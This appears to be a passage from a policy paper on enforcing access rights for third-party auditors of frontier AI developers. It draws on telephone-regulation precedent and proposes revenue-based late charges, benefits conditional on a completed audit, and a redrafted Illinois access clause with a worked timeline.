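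A charge based on revenue would suit companies of different sizes better. At 5% of average daily revenue, a developer with annual revenue of $500 million would owe about $68,000 per day of delay, and one with $20 billion would owe about $2.7 million. The money should go to the state, because an auditor who received it would profit from asking for things the developer couldn't deliver.

A developer could incur an automatic charge for an honest mistake, so it should be able to ask the panel to cancel the charge. Automatic charges are also harder to introduce than the telephone credits. The Bell companies accepted those credits to win approval, but a legislature would have to impose the charges on developers, who could then challenge them.

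### A benefit that depends on a finished audit

The long-distance condition is the strongest evidence from telephone regulation for withholding something a company wants until it complies. Legislators could impose similar conditions on AI developers in several ways.

| Benefit | Who would value it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour | Developers that expect negligence suits | Injured people lose claims, perhaps because of a lenient audit |
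| Exemption from overlapping state rules | Developers that operate nationally | Only Congress can offer it in full, and people lose state protections |
| Government contracts | Developers that sell to agencies | Little effect on a company with no product or no public customers |
| Permission to operate | Every developer that the law covers | Officials may be afraid to withhold it |

A narrow safe harbour would be easiest to defend. For example, a developer that completed its audit could be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and an injured person could rebut that presumption with evidence. A full exemption from liability would give the developer a strong reason to find a lenient auditor.

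Relief from state rules could be worth more to developers, who face what Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the federal draft of June 2026 combined twice-yearly audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. But neither Tech Times nor Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the freeze as something a developer had to earn. If it applied from the start, it was like letting a Bell company sell long-distance service before it opened its local market. A better bill would exempt each developer from state laws only after its first complete audit, and only for a year at a time.

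That trade has opponents. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). A yearly exemption would partly address their objection, but only if the federal audit were at least as demanding as the state duties it replaced.

Making audit access a condition of government contracts raises fewer legal problems, since an agency can usually set terms for its suppliers. But an agency that badly needs a particular model may waive the condition, and a company that only uses its models internally would have no contract to lose. The RAISE Act 2.0 would cover such companies based on their development spending, so contracts alone would not reach everyone it regulates.

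Illinois already has the basis for a stronger condition. From 1 January 2027, it will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current annual disclosure statement. Legislators could require each renewal from 2029 to include proof of a completed audit. Legislators would also have to raise the present fine for a missing statement, which at $1,000 a day comes to only $365,000 a year, or let the attorney general seek a court order.

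A renewal requirement would avoid a weakness of the long-distance condition, which lost much of its force once a Bell company had its approval. Renewal should depend on whether the audit is complete, not on whether its findings are good. Otherwise the auditor would be deciding whether its client could stay in business, and would face enormous pressure. Even a condition limited to completion would encourage developers to seek a quick audit as much as a thorough one.

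### Redrafting the Illinois access clause

A replacement for the present clause could read as follows:

> (1) Within 10 days of a written request, the developer must give the auditor:
>
> (a) the full results and logs of safety tests on its frontier models, including earlier versions and models in internal use;
>
> (b) records of incidents, and of decisions to release a model or use it internally;
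>
> (c) supervised use of those models, and interviews with the staff responsible for them;
>
> (d) anything else relevant to compliance that the developer's safety staff are allowed to see, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit.
>
> (2) The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and leave notes and copies there. It must allow notes and keep them for five years.
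>
> (3) The developer must make any objection within 3 days of the request. The review panel must rule within 10 days of the objection, and the developer must comply within 2 days of the ruling. From the fifth day after the request, the auditor may read the disputed material on the premises until the panel rules, unless the panel orders a hold for a specific security reason.
>
> (4) For each day that material is late, the developer owes the State 5% of its average daily revenue, unless the panel cancels the charge for good cause.
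>
> (5) The auditor must list in its report everything that arrived late or not at all, and send the unredacted report to the Agency and the Attorney General.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue has published a report saying that its new model passed its safety tests. The auditor asks for the test results from earlier versions, to see how many failed and what the company changed. The developer thinks the earlier results are trade secrets and the final results are enough. The dates given under the present wording are invented, because the Act sets none.

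| Day | Present wording | Redrafted wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor asks for the results | The auditor asks for the results |
| 3 | The developer's lawyers begin to review the request | The developer objects and the panel takes the case |
| 5 | The review continues | The panel orders no hold, so the auditor starts reading on the premises |
| 13 | The review continues | The panel rules for the auditor |
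| 15 | The review continues | The developer's time to hand over the results runs out |
| 20 | The review continues | The developer hands them over five days late and owes about $13.7 million |
| 30 | The developer offers a summary | The auditor has compared the early results with the published report |
| 60 | The auditor rejects the summary and complains to the attorney general | The auditor is working on other parts of the audit |
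| 120 | The attorney general is still deciding whether to sue, and the developer releases its next model | The auditor sends officials the full report |
| 180 | The auditor signs a report stating that it saw only a summary | |

A willing developer would hand over the results in the first week under either wording, so the new clause would matter only when a developer was reluctant or badly organised. Its drawback is that if the panel ruled for the developer on day 13, the auditor could already have been reading the developer's secrets for eight days.

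The developer could still go to court on day 14. If a judge suspended the ruling, the auditor would lose access to the results but could still report what it had read. A developer could also claim it had deleted the early results, so the law would need to separately require developers to keep them. No wording would help if the auditor never asked for the results.

### Detailed law or expert agency?

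Detailed duties also attract lawsuits. SBC's suit against the long-distance condition, for instance, succeeded at first even though Congress had written the condition in detail. A developer could likewise challenge the daily charge or the panel's powers in court. Every number in the redrafted clause is also a guess, and only legislators could correct it.

Supporters of an expert agency, including the former FCC chairmen Hundt and Wheeler, think regulators can keep up with the technology better than a statute can. The New York bill follows this approach for access by requiring a state office to review its rules every year in light of changes in the market for auditors, gaps in earlier audits and new scientific understanding of catastrophic risk. In September, US Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give the federal government much wider power, including the power to block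 unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, given to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2026) repeated R Street's opposite view that Congress left the FCC too much discretion. He added that the agency used merger reviews to extract "voluntary concessions" that it couldn't have obtained through ordinary procedures. An AI agency that could withhold permission to operate might be tempted to do the same, which is another reason to tie permission to a plain fact such as a finished audit.

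Congress gave the FCC a test for network elements without defining it, so the agency's long struggle over them doesn't show that agency discretion was the main problem. A better statute would itself set the deadlines, the panel, access during a dispute and the charge for lateness, since none of these depends on technology. The agency could add to the list of records under an express grant of authority, which would help its rules survive in court. It should not be able to remove the minimum items, because developers would lobby it to do so.

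### Should voluntary standards come first?

The trade groups that called the Illinois audit premature have a reasonable case. Auditors and developers are still learning which records are useful, and a law passed too early could require expensive work from which readers learn little. METR's voluntary reviews have already tested arrangements that no legislature had thought of, such as letting an evaluator list the evidence it can't discuss.

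Ramzanali warned in testimony about relying on promises. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into at least eight American telephone and internet carriers. In January 2025 the FCC required carriers to secure their networks, but that November, under a new chairman, it dropped the requirement and relied on the carriers' voluntary commitments. The reversal shows how quickly a regulator can replace a duty with a promise, though it doesn't prove that security got worse. ARI and its allies similarly complain that AI companies' commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

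Illinois has in effect chosen to do both, since its audit duty begins in 2028 and the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors before then. Legislators could ask those companies to publish how long their auditors waited for each kind of record during 2027, and use those waiting times to set the law's deadlines.
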